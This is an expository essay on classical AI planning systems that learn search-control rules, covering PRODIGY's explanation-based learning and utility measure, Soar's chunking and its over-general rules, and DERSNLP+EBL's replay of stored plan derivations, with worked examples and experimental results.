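Suppose a planner plans jobs for a metal workshop, and its theory contains four facts. Rolling makes a part cylindrical but leaves it hot and rough. Turning a part on a lathe also makes it cylindrical and rough, but leaves it cold. Polishing works only on a cold part. No action cools a part.

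Someone brings in a square steel bar and asks for a polished cylinder.

1. The planner chooses rolling as the way to make the bar cylindrical.
2. It then looks for a way to get the bar polished. If it polishes before rolling, the rolling makes the surface rough again. If it polishes after rolling, the bar is too hot, and nothing will cool it.
3. The planner gives up on rolling, goes back and chooses the lathe. It turns the bar, polishes it and has a plan.
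4. It now proves that the first choice had to fail. The proof uses the two effects of rolling, the condition for polishing, the lack of any cooling action, and the fact that the customer wants the part polished.
5. The proof doesn't use the fact that the bar was steel or square, so the planner drops those details and replaces this bar with any part x.

The resulting rule rejects rolling as a way to make an object cylindrical if the object must also end up polished. When a later problem calls for a polished brass rod, the planner chooses the lathe without first trying rolling. It still considers rolling for parts that don't need polishing.

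The rule for UCPOP also requires that the part was not polished at the start. Unlike the rule above, it therefore allows rolling for parts that arrive polished. A change in the theory about what rolling does to a surface could explain the difference.

### Four target concepts and three kinds of rule

PRODIGY decides which unfinished plan to extend, which goal to work on, which action to use for that goal, and which objects to use in the action. Minton gave it four target concepts to look for at these decisions, and each leads to one kind of rule.

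| Target concept | What happened | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The choice led to a solution | Prefer |
| Failure | No solution could follow from the choice | Reject |
| Sole alternative | Every other option failed | Select |
| Goal interference | The choice undid something the plan had already achieved | Prefer |

Minton and Carbonell (1987) explain in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* that the proofs need a theory of the planner as well as a theory of the domain. To prove that rolling fails in the workshop, the planner also needs the rule that a choice fails when every way of continuing from it fails. Zito-Wolf thought the planner was an especially good subject for this kind of learning because people had designed it and could describe its behaviour exactly.

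PRODIGY could learn from the goal interference in Sussman's three-block tower to prefer putting B on C before putting A on B. Minton used preferences instead of rejections because some interference is unavoidable. In the Sussman anomaly, where C starts on top of A, a planner that finishes one goal before starting the next will have to undo something whichever goal it takes first. Minton's version of PRODIGY planned this way, so rejecting every order that caused interference would have left it with no order to try.

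A "preference" in PRODIGY is a search preference: it tells the planner which option to try first, and if that option fails, the planner tries the next. Similarly, someone who has lost their keys might check their coat before their car without wanting the keys to be in the coat. Soar, another system that learned from its own problem solving, uses the word in much the same way.

### True rules that cost too much

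Like HACKER's critics, PRODIGY's control rules take time to check. With enough rules, a planner can become slower than it was before it learned anything. This is the utility problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, therefore required a rule's total benefits to outweigh the total cost of testing whether it applies. The measure is:

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of matching

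Suppose a rejection rule saves 400 milliseconds of search each time it applies, but takes 6 milliseconds to check and applies in only one check out of a hundred. Its utility is 400 × 0.01 − 6, or −2 milliseconds per check. Over a thousand checks, the planner spends 6 seconds checking the rule and saves 4 seconds of search, so PRODIGY discards the rule even though it is correct.

PRODIGY also tries to simplify its rules before measuring their utility. If simplifying this rule cut the time per check to 3 milliseconds, its utility would rise to +1 and PRODIGY would keep it. Zito-Wolf reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about a fifth of the rules it generated, and that both simplifying and discarding rules were critical to its performance.

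The measure has weaknesses. *COMPOSER*, an account of a later learning system, points out that a rule's value depends on the planner that uses it. If two rules blocked the same dead end, either would be worth having alone, but once the planner had one, the other would add only the work of checking it. Zito-Wolf also noted that PRODIGY can attribute some of the savings from good rules to ineffective ones, and so rate the good rules too low.

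Unlike HACKER, PRODIGY has a routine way to drop a lesson, but it drops one because the lesson takes too much computation to use, whether or not the reason for the lesson still holds. *Planning and learning in PRODIGY* (Joseph, Knoblock and Minton, 1995) describes all of the system's learning as serving a single goal, improving the planner's search. That goal persists across tasks and determines which lessons PRODIGY keeps, but PRODIGY's designers gave it that goal, just as PANDORA's designer gave PANDORA the goal of staying dry.

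### How much faster PRODIGY became

Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. In each domain, the planner learned rules from a set of training problems, measured their utility in a second phase, and was then tested on randomly generated problems of increasing difficulty. According to Zito-Wolf, the learned rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. In two of the three domains, the learned rules also did better than macros, which are stored sequences of steps reused as a unit.

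Most of the useful rules came from failures or goal interference. Zito-Wolf was cautious about treating this as confirmation of Schank's view that failure is the best teacher. PRODIGY could learn from a successful choice only if it had solved the whole problem, but it had fewer restrictions on learning from failures. Minton's book also didn't give the number of rules of each type before PRODIGY discarded the poor ones, so it's unclear whether successes produced worse rules or just fewer of them.

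Etzioni's explanation in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) has more to do with the shape of the proofs. PRODIGY depends on finding proofs that are not recursive, meaning that they don't contain a smaller version of the same proof. A proof that a planner can clear a block with a tower on top is recursive, because it has to show that the planner can clear the next block up, and so on to the top. A rule from such a proof would fit towers of that height and could be slow to check. Zito-Wolf explains in his summary of Etzioni's work that proofs of success are often recursive, while proofs of failure tend not to be. On this account, the advantage of failures came from the domains Minton chose. Etzioni also found domains in which explanation-based learning doesn't speed up the planner at all.

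The measurements were open to question. Experimenters usually gave a planner a time limit on each problem, and if it ran out of time, they counted only the time up to the limit. In *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL*, Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991) used invented data to show how much this can matter. Their example compares two versions of a planner, one with learning and one without, on the same five problems.

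With a one-second limit, the planner takes 2.975 seconds in total with learning and 2.5 without, so learning appears to make it 19% slower. With a three-second limit, the version with learning solves all five problems in about 3.6 seconds. The version without learning takes 4.5 seconds and still can't solve the fifth, so learning now appears to save almost 20%. The version without learning needs six seconds for the fifth problem alone, so if the limit is long enough for it to finish, learning saves almost 52%.

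Leaving out the unsolved problems doesn't help. These tend to be the hard ones, where learning can help most, and without them the learning version looks 62% slower at the one-second limit. Segre and colleagues concluded that methods like these could mislead researchers, not that the earlier results were wrong. They approved of how Minton's tests kept training problems separate from test problems.

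Etzioni and Etzioni (1994) responded in *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments* with tests in which the choice of time limit could not bias the result in favour of a speed-up. They applied the tests to data from Minton's three sets of problems, each with about a hundred problems and a limit of 150 seconds per problem. The table gives the total time in seconds, with the number of unsolved problems in brackets. Etzioni's program STATIC derives control rules from the description of a domain, without solving example problems.

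| Source of control rules | Blocks | Robot and rooms | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,182 (12) | 4,347 (18) | 4,391 (23) |
| PRODIGY's own learning | 139 (0) | 292 (0) | 1,262 (6) |
| STATIC | 47 (0) | 226 (0) | 685 (1) |
| Human experts | 46 (0) | 193 (0) | 948 (4) |

By these totals, learning made PRODIGY about sixteen times as fast on blocks problems, fifteen times on robot problems and three and a half times on scheduling problems. These gains are larger than Zito-Wolf reported, but a few hard problems can dominate a total. If the twelve unsolved blocks problems count as 150 seconds each, they make up 1,800 of the 2,182 seconds.

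The time limit doesn't undermine the blocks and robot results. PRODIGY solved all of those problems with its learned rules, so a longer limit could only have increased the time it took without them. The scheduling result is less certain because six problems remained unsolved even after learning.

Etzioni and Etzioni didn't apply their statistical tests to the most obvious comparison, between PRODIGY with its learned rules and PRODIGY with none. They did find that the human experts' rules beat the learned ones by a statistically significant margin on the blocks and robot problems. So the learned rules were a large improvement, but not as close to the human ones as Minton's own tests had suggested.

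### Why a proved rule adds no new goal

In 1981 Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed describing a program only by its goals and what it knows. An observer can then predict that the program will choose actions it knows will lead to its goals, without looking at how it works inside. Newell called this the knowledge level. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, asked what learning looks like at that level.

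At this level, an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. A chess player who has learned the rules therefore already knows how to play perfectly, although no real player could work it out. This describes people poorly, but it separates two kinds of learning. Some programs take in new facts or guess at general rules that go beyond their evidence, while others only get faster at using the knowledge they already had.

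Dietterich's example of the second kind is LEX2, a program that solves integrals. It begins with all the standard methods and could eventually solve any solvable integral by trying them in every combination. From practice, it learns when to use each method. It then finds the same answers sooner, so nothing has changed at the knowledge level. Dietterich later made the same argument about explanation-based learning in general. The program that learned when stacking is safe could already judge any two objects before its first example.

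Dietterich, following Newell, counts an agent's goals as part of its knowledge, so a lesson that leaves the knowledge level unchanged also leaves the goals unchanged. For HACKER and CHEF, the evidence that lessons had not become preferences came from what the programs did in particular examples. For PRODIGY, there is a general argument. The rule against rolling follows from the workshop's theory and the way the planner searches. Without the rule, the planner would try rolling, fail, and then try the lathe. The rule removes a branch that contains no plans, so the planner can still find every plan it could find before.

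STATIC provides some evidence for this view. Etzioni (1990) found that it matched PRODIGY's learning in all three of Minton's domains, and the table above shows that it took less time in each. STATIC learns without solving training problems, so it has no failures to learn from. The content of its rules must therefore already be in the domain description, and PRODIGY's failures guided it to the relevant parts.

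Dietterich's conclusion implies that a chess grandmaster has learned nothing since first hearing the rules, which he called "very unsatisfying". He therefore divided the grandmaster into one part that knows the rules and another that stores patterns of good and bad positions, and the second part does gain knowledge. PRODIGY can be divided in the same way, and its store of control rules then gains knowledge about searching. But those rules are about which options to try, and the goals still come from whoever sets the problem.

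The argument also depends on the planner having unlimited time. Segre and colleagues agreed that explanation-based learning gives a planner no new knowledge of its domain, but noted that a planner with a short time limit can solve more problems after learning than before. Learning therefore changes what the planner can do in practice, though not its goals.

### When the first plan wins

Neither a correct rejection nor a ranking removes any solutions, but a ranking can change which solution the planner finds first, and a planner may stop at the first one.

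An example from Dietterich's later work shows that an agent's goals and knowledge may not determine which action it takes. Garfield is hungry and finds several refrigerators that he believes all contain food. An observer can predict that he will open one, but not which one. If Garfield had a rule that ranked white refrigerators first, he would open a white one every time, even though his goal and his beliefs about food would be the same.

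In the workshop, the planner can make a plain cylinder by rolling or with the lathe. Suppose it tries the lathe first, succeeds, and learns to prefer it. From then on, it stops once it finds a plan that uses the lathe. If the lathe takes an hour and rolling takes a minute, each of these plans is correct but takes 59 minutes longer than necessary. The proof behind the preference shows only that the lathe works, not that it is the best option.

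The proof limits which preferences the planner can acquire. In a problem that Veloso and colleagues describe, a planner has to make a hole in a part and can use either of two twist drills. If it succeeds with one of them, the proof depends on the tool being a twist drill but not on which one it is, so the resulting rule applies equally to both. The planner could come to prefer one kind of action over another, but it would be harder for it to acquire a preference for a particular drill.

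Tambe and Rosenbloom (1993) studied a similar problem in *On Masking Effect*. In their simulated world, an agent has to reach a destination quickly without being caught by a pursuer. When the pursuer comes into view, the agent works out a route to a hiding place behind a wall and stores the route in learned rules. Later it meets the pursuer in a similar situation, but this time there is a closer hiding place. The agent follows the learned rules to the farther one. Without the rules, it would have planned a route to the closer one.

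The lesson is hard to correct because the agent does hide successfully. Tambe and Rosenbloom point out that methods for repairing learned rules start only after a failure, and here there is none. The traveller who always takes hand luggage likewise has no failure to prompt a correction.

This is a problem for Dietterich's argument, at least if it is meant to cover everything a system does. He later proposed judging what a system knows by what it would do with unlimited computing power. But an agent that takes the first route its rules supply would still go to the farther wall, because it never begins the search that would find the closer one. By that test, learning has changed more than the agent's speed. The argument holds for the set of plans a planner could find, but not always for the plan it carries out.

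The goals stay the same despite this change in behaviour. The agent is supposed to be quick, and it is slower than it could be because it has overlooked something, not because it compared the two walls and chose the farther one. Nobody gave the workshop planner a goal of saving time, so it isn't giving up 59 minutes to use the lathe either. By 1995, Veloso and colleagues were working on control rules that would lead PRODIGY to better plans as well as faster searches. With such rules, a planner could learn to try rolling first for plain cylinders without any change in its goal.

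PRODIGY also checks the goal separately from its control rules. It accepts a plan only if the simulated steps lead to a state in which the whole goal is true. A control rule can affect which plans reach this check and in what order, but it can't make PRODIGY accept a plan that leaves the part unpolished when the customer asked for it polished.

### When the theory is wrong

All of this depends on the theory being correct. Zito-Wolf considered that an unreasonable requirement for most real domains, where knowledge is incomplete and events are uncertain. PRODIGY's builders were aware of the problem. Joseph and colleagues describe PRODIGY as starting from a theory that may be incomplete, and some of its learning methods refined that theory.

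The workshop's theory included the claim that nothing cools a part down. In reality, a hot part left on a bench will be cold by the next morning. The proof that rolling fails is still valid within the theory, but its conclusion is false because the workshop could roll a part today and polish it tomorrow.

A false preference would do limited harm here, because the planner would still try rolling after the lathe failed. The rejection rule removes rolling altogether. If the lathe breaks down, the planner will report that it can't make a polished cylinder, although it has everything it needs to make one.

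PRODIGY would be unlikely to discover the mistake by planning. It would no longer try rolling for these parts, and if it did, its theory would lead to the same dead end. The utility measure wouldn't help either, because it would count the search time the rule saved as a benefit. If someone later added the missing fact about cooling to the theory, the planner would still have to drop the old rule or prove it again. Measuring the time a rule takes and saves doesn't include rechecking its proof.

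The false rejection therefore comes closer to a standing preference than PRODIGY's preference rules do. It makes the planner avoid rolling in every order for a polished cylinder, whether or not the reason for avoiding it holds, and the planner will fail at the task rather than roll the part. Someone watching the workshop while the lathe was broken could easily see this as an aversion to rolling.

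The same person could learn more by giving the planner other jobs. If a customer wants a cylinder and doesn't care about the surface, the planner can still choose rolling. If a part arrives already rolled and cold, the planner has it polished, because the rule only covers choosing to roll and the planner has no goal of keeping rolled parts out of the workshop.

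## Soar and learned rules that are never erased

In its original design, Soar could not remove or change a rule it had learned, whereas PRODIGY could drop one that took too long to check. Soar could therefore correct a mistake only by learning something more.

John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed Soar in the early 1980s as one program for many kinds of task, from sliding-tile puzzles to configuring computers. Their paper *Chunking in Soar* (1985) describes Soar's long-term knowledge as consisting entirely of if-then rules. Soar learns only by chunking, which adds a new rule when Soar has worked something out. The three researchers wanted to know whether such a simple mechanism could be enough for learning in general.

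### Learning from being stuck

In Soar, an operator is an action the system can choose. In the Eight Puzzle, where eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty cell, each operator moves a neighbouring tile into the empty cell. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how Soar chooses an operator.

1. All the rules that match the current situation fire. Some propose operators and others evaluate them.
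2. These rules attach search preferences to the operators. *Acceptable* makes an operator a candidate, and *reject* rules it out. *Better* and *worse* rank it against another operator, while *best* and *worst* put it at the top or bottom of the whole list.
3. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to pick an operator. It removes rejected operators before it looks at any rankings.
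4. Further rules carry out the chosen operator, and the cycle starts again.

Soar reaches an impasse when its preferences don't settle which operator to choose. Several candidates may tie, with nothing to rank them, or two operators may conflict, each ranked above the other. Soar then opens a subgoal to resolve the impasse, where it can use all its knowledge, for example to simulate where each operator would lead. Once it has enough preferences to choose, the subgoal ends, and chunking stores a rule that will supply the same preferences immediately next time.

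An impasse is a milder failure than a bad result such as a fallen soufflé, because Soar only lacks the knowledge to decide what to do. Many chunks (the rules that chunking creates) record an answer that worked. But the search can also reach dead ends, and a chunk that rejects one is the same kind of lesson as PRODIGY's rejection rules.

### Where a chunk gets its conditions

In an example from Laird and colleagues, Soar has to get the empty cell into the centre of the puzzle. It can move any of three tiles but has no rule for choosing between them. In the subgoal, it simulates moving tile 8 to the left, which leaves the centre empty. It then learns a rule that marks such a move as a success.

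The learned rule's conditions are the facts Soar used in the subgoal that existed before the subgoal began. Current versions of Soar find them by working backwards from the result. If the rule that produced the result tested one of these older facts, that fact becomes a condition. If the rule tested something created in the subgoal, Soar goes back to the rule that created it and repeats the process. Soar then replaces the particular objects with variables.

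Soar never checked which tile it was moving, so the new rule applies to any tile. It applies only if the move puts the empty cell where the current goal requires it, because in the subgoal Soar compared the simulated board with the desired one.

The 1985 version of chunking also removed conditions that seemed to exclude almost nothing, to make rules faster to check. In the puzzle, some of these conditions together implied that the empty cell was moving to a cell with four neighbours. Only the centre has four, so without those conditions the rule also covered moves to the edges and corners. This improved the rule because a move that puts the empty cell in the right place succeeds wherever that place is. Laird and colleagues acknowledged that removing conditions slightly raised the risk of an overly general rule, but said this had never caused a problem in practice.

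### A robot that rejects the lift

A missing condition can do more harm when the rule rejects something. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building where the lift opens only for someone carrying a pass. The lift takes one minute, and a ramp takes ten. On Monday the robot has a parcel for the third floor and no pass.

1. Rules propose the lift and the ramp, but no rule ranks them, so there is a tie.
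2. In the subgoal, one rule looks through the robot's load and copies any pass it finds onto a scratch list. There is no pass, so the list stays empty.
3. Another rule finds that the lift is an option, that a parcel has to go upstairs, and that there is no pass on the list. It rejects the lift.
4. Soar traces the rejection back. The first two facts are older than the subgoal, so they become conditions. The third is the absence of something from a list that the subgoal made. No rule created this absence, so Soar has nothing to trace and leaves it out.

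The new chunk rejects the lift whenever a parcel has to go upstairs. On Tuesday the robot has a pass, but the chunk fires immediately and leaves the ramp as the only candidate. There is no impasse, so the robot never checks for a pass.

Everything the robot believed on Monday was true. The error arose when Soar summarised its reasoning, whereas PRODIGY's false rule about rolling came from a false theory. The *Procedural Knowledge Learning* page of the current Soar manual lists this kind of omission as a known source of over-general rules. A programmer can avoid it by having the rule check the robot's load directly. The load existed before the subgoal, so "the robot has no pass" can then become a condition.

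### Correcting the decision

In a seminar abstract printed in AIList Digest's *AIList V6 #4* (1988), Laird wrote that Soar learned only by chunking, which could add rules but not change or forget them. Neither the learning mechanism nor the problem solver could inspect the rules already in memory. Soar's builders had suggested that chunking and general problem solving might be enough for all cognitive learning. Laird called this "a radical hypothesis", especially for a system that had trouble recovering from its mistakes.

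Laird's solution, described in *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (1988), was to correct decisions and leave the stored rules alone. Soar deliberately reconsiders a decision that might be wrong. If it finds a better choice, it makes that choice in a subgoal, and chunking turns the correction into a new rule. In similar situations later, the old and new rules both fire, and the new one has to prevail. The paper demonstrated the method for rules that control search and proposed extensions to other kinds of knowledge. The method needed no change to Soar's basic design.

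The content of the new rule depends on the old one. If the old rule ranked the ramp above the lift, a new rule with the opposite ranking would conflict with it and cause another impasse. A new rule that rejects the ramp when the robot has a pass would work, because Soar removes rejected operators before it compares the rest.

The robot's actual mistake is harder to override. The old rule rejects the lift before Soar considers rankings, so even a *best* preference can't bring it back. Present-day Soar also has a *require* preference, which it considers before rejections, so it could learn to require the lift when the robot has a pass. The preferences listed in 1985 had no equivalent.

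Laird (2022) notes that additional preferences can always resolve an impasse over operators, although in extreme cases Soar has to make new copies of some operators. A copy could help the robot too, but the old rule would also reject the copy unless it differed from the original in something the rule checks. For example, if the rule looks for an operator named "take the lift", the copy could be named "take the lift with a pass".

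After the correction, the robot has two rules that together do what one correct rule would have done. The old rule still works on days without a pass, and the new one makes an exception for days with one. If the new rule also leaves out a condition, Soar will need a third rule to correct it.

The number of rules can grow quickly even when nothing goes wrong. *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, by Rosenbloom and Aasman, gives an example in which Soar learns what counts as a "good" object. The first good object is large, square and on wheels, and Soar stores one rule that recalls every description that might matter, from "wheeled" and "square" to "any shape". The second is a large ellipse on tracks, so Soar adds four rules to reject "wheeled", "square", "regular" and "polygon". The third object, a stationary rectangle, is not good, so Soar adds a rule to reject "any mobility".

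Soar now uses six rules to reach the right answer on two points, that a good object must be mobile and that it can have any shape. The first rule still retrieves all the original descriptions each time, and the other five remove the wrong ones.

### Mistakes that look like success

Laird's method needs some sign that a decision may be wrong. The robot's parcel arrives by the ramp, so there is no failed task to investigate, but a person could point out the lift. *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird, Hucka and colleagues, 1990) used a robot arm, a camera and real blocks to show that Soar could correct and extend its domain theory from outside guidance through chunking.

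Tambe and Rosenbloom, whose agent ran to the farther wall because of a learned rule, looked for a way to catch such mistakes without waiting for a failure. They called the problem masking, because the learned rule hides a better plan. Psychologists had long known that people, too, may stick with a familiar solution when a better one is available. Tambe and Rosenbloom thought that some masking was unavoidable but that a system could limit the damage.

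In another of their examples, the agent plans a route without knowing where the pursuer is and stores it as a rule. Later it learns the pursuer's position, but the rule still sends it along the same route. It runs into the pursuer and has to hide and plan again. Without the rule, it would have chosen a route that avoided the pursuer.

To make the rule exact, the agent would have to find every position from which the pursuer could intercept it and store each one as an exception. This takes a lot of computation, and checking all the exceptions could make the rule slower than planning from scratch. A single exception that applies whenever the pursuer's position is known takes little computation but is too broad, since the pursuer may be too far away to matter.

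In Tambe and Rosenbloom's solution, the agent makes two checks after the rule supplies a plan. It first simply checks whether it knows where the pursuer is. If it does, it simulates the plan to see whether the pursuer would intercept it, and replans only if so. The delivery robot could similarly check whether it has a pass before accepting the ramp, and compare the two routes only if it does. The old rule would stay in memory, but the robot could override it.

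### The cost of keeping every rule

Soar also faced the utility problem, but it couldn't discard slow rules as PRODIGY did, so its rules had to be quick to check. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, proposed limiting what the rules could express.

Laird and colleagues had already described how a single rule can become slow to match. Suppose Soar learns a rule that moves a tile and copies the positions of the seven tiles that stay put. Any of those seven tiles can match any of the rule's seven similar conditions, so there are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040, ways to match the rule to one board. They replaced the seven conditions with one, which matches seven times, and put the copying in a separate rule.

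Restricting the language so that each property of an object has only one value can prevent this kind of growth, because a condition about that property can then match in only one way. But a programmer can no longer list seven tiles as parts of a board and write one rule about any of them, so the system may need several narrower rules in place of a general one.

The total number of rules turned out to be less of a barrier. By the mid-1990s, Robert Doorenbos had shown that a system could learn over a million rules and still use them efficiently. But efficiency doesn't make the rules correct. The rule against the lift has only two conditions, so it would be among the rules that take the least computation to keep, whether or not it is right.

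### When chunking adds knowledge

Dietterich had classed chunking as a method that only makes a system faster at using what it already knows. Soar's builders, Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell (1987), replied with a counterexample in *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar*, using chunking to learn new facts in two simple memory tasks, recognising items and recalling them.

Recall is the harder of the two to achieve by chunking. If Soar copied a word directly from what it was shown, seeing the word would become a condition of the new rule, and Soar could recall the word only while looking at it. Instead, Soar builds its own copy from letters it already knows. This copy doesn't depend on the original, so the new rule can produce the word later in response to a separate cue.

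Soar could have built any other word from the same letters, so in one sense the word was already implicit in what it knew. Rosenbloom and Aasman answer that being able to construct something differs from believing it. In their example, a system believes dolphins are fish, and someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. It can explain this by supposing that dolphins are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. It could have constructed that explanation before, but had little reason to believe it until it heard about Fred.

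This limits Dietterich's argument to rules that follow from what a system already believes. Chunking can also turn a mere possibility into a belief, so whether it has added anything new depends on what happened in the subgoal.

Another reason a chunk would not leave a lasting goal behind in the 1985 design is that Soar created subgoals only in response to impasses and removed each one when its impasse was resolved. In present-day Soar, goals are ordinary data that rules can read and change, and Laird (2022) includes long-term goals among the things an agent can keep in its memory for facts. A learned rule could therefore add a goal that returns in later tasks, but the chunks in these examples only store facts or help to choose operators.

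### Chunking in present-day Soar

Soar's developers have since rebuilt chunking to produce rules that are more general and more reliable. The older version often stored the exact numbers it had worked with, while the new one works out which numbers can vary and within what limits. According to the Soar manual, an agent that does arithmetic learned 1,263 rules with the older version and needs only eight with the new one.

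The manual defines a correct rule as one that gives the same result as the original reasoning would have. This definition would rule out the robot's chunk, because without the chunk the robot would check for a pass on Tuesday and not reject the lift. It would not rule out a chunk based on a false belief. If the workshop planner from the PRODIGY example ran on Soar, a rule against rolling could count as correct as long as the planner still believed that nothing cools a part down.

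Soar doesn't learn a rule if the reasoning behind it involved a random choice, since the same reasoning could come out differently next time. It also has an optional filter that blocks rules like the one against the lift, where the subgoal's reasoning depended on something being absent from its own working notes. The filter is off by default, partly because some agents test for absences so often that they would learn nothing with the filter on. Version 9.6.0 has no other optional filter of this kind, although the manual describes several more ways rules can go wrong.

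For example, while working on a subgoal, Soar may try an operator only because every other option has failed. By default, the chunk leaves out the reasons for choosing that operator over others, so it can later lead Soar to favor the last resort without checking the alternatives. Programmers can set Soar to include those reasons, though this slows it somewhat. They can also trace a suspicious rule back through the steps that produced it, which the original Soar could not do for itself.

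All chunking is now off by default. Soar still builds a temporary rule when a subgoal produces a result, but removes that rule as soon as its conditions stop holding. Under this default, Soar would remove the robot's rule against the lift before Tuesday.

### How many narrow rules can look like a dislike

With chunking on, the original Soar is the closest classical match to the idea of lessons that build up over a system's lifetime. Its rules carry over from one task to the next and are never erased. But most of the chunks described here also refer to the problem Soar was solving. For example, the robot's rule includes a parcel that has to go upstairs, so it doesn't apply when the robot goes upstairs to recharge.

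This protection can weaken as rules accumulate. Suppose the robot's first trip upstairs to recharge also falls on a day when it has no pass. It reaches a new impasse, makes the same mistake, and learns to reject the lift when it needs to recharge. A third rule might cover cleaning and a fourth collecting the post. After a year, the robot might take the ramp on every regular errand, even with a pass in its load each time. If the ramp closed, it would still reject the lift and have no way upstairs.

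The robot's behaviour on these errands is close to a standing preference. It avoids the lift even though it has a pass, and an observer could reasonably conclude that it dislikes the lift. But each rule covers only one errand, and the robot has no goal of staying out of the lift. If someone gave it a pass and asked it to carry a chair upstairs for the first time, none of the old rules would apply, and it could take the lift.

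If the original subgoal had never checked what the errand was, chunking would have left the errand out of the learned rule's conditions. A single Monday without a pass would then have been enough to make the robot reject the lift for the chair as well.

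## Learning when not to reuse a plan

Soar's delivery robot could no longer use the lift because a learned rule rejected the lift at every later choice. DERSNLP+EBL, a case-based planner from Arizona State University, also learned from its failures what to reject. But it only rejected old cases as starting points for new plans, so it could still find every plan it could before.

### Replaying old decisions

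Unlike CHEF, which stored finished recipes and edited them, DERSNLP+EBL stores the decisions that led to a plan, such as adding a step to achieve a goal or ordering two steps so that neither undoes the other's effect. When a new problem resembles an old one, it goes through the old decisions in order and repeats only those that still have a purpose, so it skips any step the new problem doesn't need. CHEF's chocolate soufflé kept an egg white that had been added to offset strawberry juice. A planner that had stored the egg white as a decision about juice could have left it out.

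Replay produces a skeletal plan, which the planner tries to extend to cover the rest of the problem. If every extension fails, the planner backtracks over the replayed decisions and searches for a different plan. *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* (Ihrig and Kambhampati, 1997) calls this a retrieval failure, even if the planner later solves the problem. The skeletal plan contains all the advice from the old case and nothing else, so the planner can trace the failure to that advice.

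### A package off the route

In one of their examples, a plane has to collect a package and take it to another airport. With city names added, the plane starts in Phoenix and has to take a package from Denver to Chicago. The stored case holds the decisions behind the obvious plan, which is to fly to Denver, load the package, fly to Chicago and unload it.

In the new problem, a second package must go from Dallas to Chicago. The only plane can't visit the same airport twice, a rule Ihrig and Kambhampati added for their first tests.

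1. The planner replays the case. In the skeletal plan, the plane flies from Phoenix to Denver and from there to Chicago.
2. To deal with the second package, the planner first tries assuming that it is already in Chicago. This contradicts the description of the problem.
3. The other options fail too. The package isn't on the plane, and the plane can't pick it up in Phoenix or Denver. Any detour to Dallas would bring the plane back to an airport it had already visited.
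4. The planner explains each dead end by a small set of facts that conflict. For the first, the plan relies on the second package starting in Chicago, and it doesn't start there.
5. It then works back through the decisions that led to the dead end. It had relied on the package being in Chicago because someone wanted it there. The explanation becomes "the second package has to get to Chicago, and it doesn't start there", which describes the problem and no longer mentions the planner's decisions.
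6. When every extension has failed, the planner combines the explanations into one condition.

By this condition, replaying the case will fail if another package has the same destination and is not already there, on the plane or on the plane's route.

The planner now drops the skeletal plan and finds one that works, such as flying from Phoenix to Dallas, Denver and Chicago. It stores the decisions behind this plan as a repairing case, leaving out any unrelated to the two packages, and files it directly under the old case. Whenever a later search leads to the old case, the planner checks the condition and uses the repairing case if the condition holds. It still uses the old case when there is only one package, or when the second package is in Denver.

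The planner could not have learned this from the finished plan alone, because a plan for two packages looks the same whether the planner reached it by extending an old case or by abandoning one.

The planner can use a repairing case more than once in the same problem. Suppose there are three packages, and the second gets in the way of the other two. For the first package, the planner retrieves the old case, finds that the condition holds, and uses the repairing case for packages one and two instead. For the third, it rejects the old case again and uses another copy of the repairing case for packages three and two. Both copies include a trip to fetch package two, so when the planner replays the second copy, it skips any step that an earlier step can replace. In a test on 30 problems, this check reduced the average plan from seven steps to six but made planning slightly slower.

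### What a bad lesson costs

DERSNLP+EBL is built on SNLP, a planner that is complete, meaning it finds a plan if one exists. Replay changes only the order in which SNLP explores its options, so DERSNLP+EBL is also complete. However, it could keep extending a hopeless skeletal plan forever, so it needs a limit on the number of steps in a plan. In practice, it can find any plan within that limit.

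The limit also produces bad lessons. The planner sometimes gives up on an extension because the plan has become too long, and its explanations leave out these dead ends, so the resulting condition may rule out a case that would have worked. Ihrig and Kambhampati acknowledge this but found that it made little practical difference. They saw duplicate stored cases as the main risk, which a cap on the number of repairing cases under each old case would prevent.

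If the planner wrongly rejects a case, it starts from the repairing case. If that fails, it backtracks to try everything else and can rediscover the rejected plan. PRODIGY's false rule against rolling did more damage because it applied during the search and ruled out every plan that used rolling to make a polished cylinder.

The lost time can still be considerable. In one of Ihrig and Kambhampati's tests, replaying badly chosen cases took 41 seconds for 30 problems, while planning from scratch took 21. If the planner has a time limit, the delay can leave a problem unsolved. Muñoz-Avila and Cox note in *Case-Based Plan Adaptation* that replay is as hard as planning from scratch in the worst case. Adapting an old plan can be harder than planning from scratch if the planner has to keep as much of the old plan as possible, but replay doesn't require this.

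### Tests with packages and planes

Ihrig and Kambhampati first tested what the failure conditions added to ordinary reuse by comparing three versions of the planner. One planned from scratch, one replayed the most similar case, and one also checked the failure conditions. Each version solved 30 problems with two goals, 30 with three and 30 with four.

One set of problems came from an artificial domain in which the planner can achieve every ordinary goal by either of two methods. A special goal undoes all the others and makes the second method impossible. The planner must therefore achieve the special goal first and then use the first method for everything else, and any stored case that used the second method will fail. Every replay led to a solution with the failure conditions, and none did without them.

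The other set used eight packages, one plane and four cities. All three versions solved every problem, but on those with four goals the planner took 2,967 seconds in total from scratch, 916 with ordinary replay and 32 with the failure conditions. On problems with two goals, the conditions saved only four seconds out of 34. For every test problem, the most similar case had already failed at least once. The results therefore show how much the conditions help when retrieval tends to go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong.

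A second experiment used random problems with six cities, six planes and six trucks. The table gives the share of 30 problems that the planner solved and its total time in seconds, with a limit of 500 seconds per problem.

| Goals | From scratch | After 20 training problems | After 120 training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
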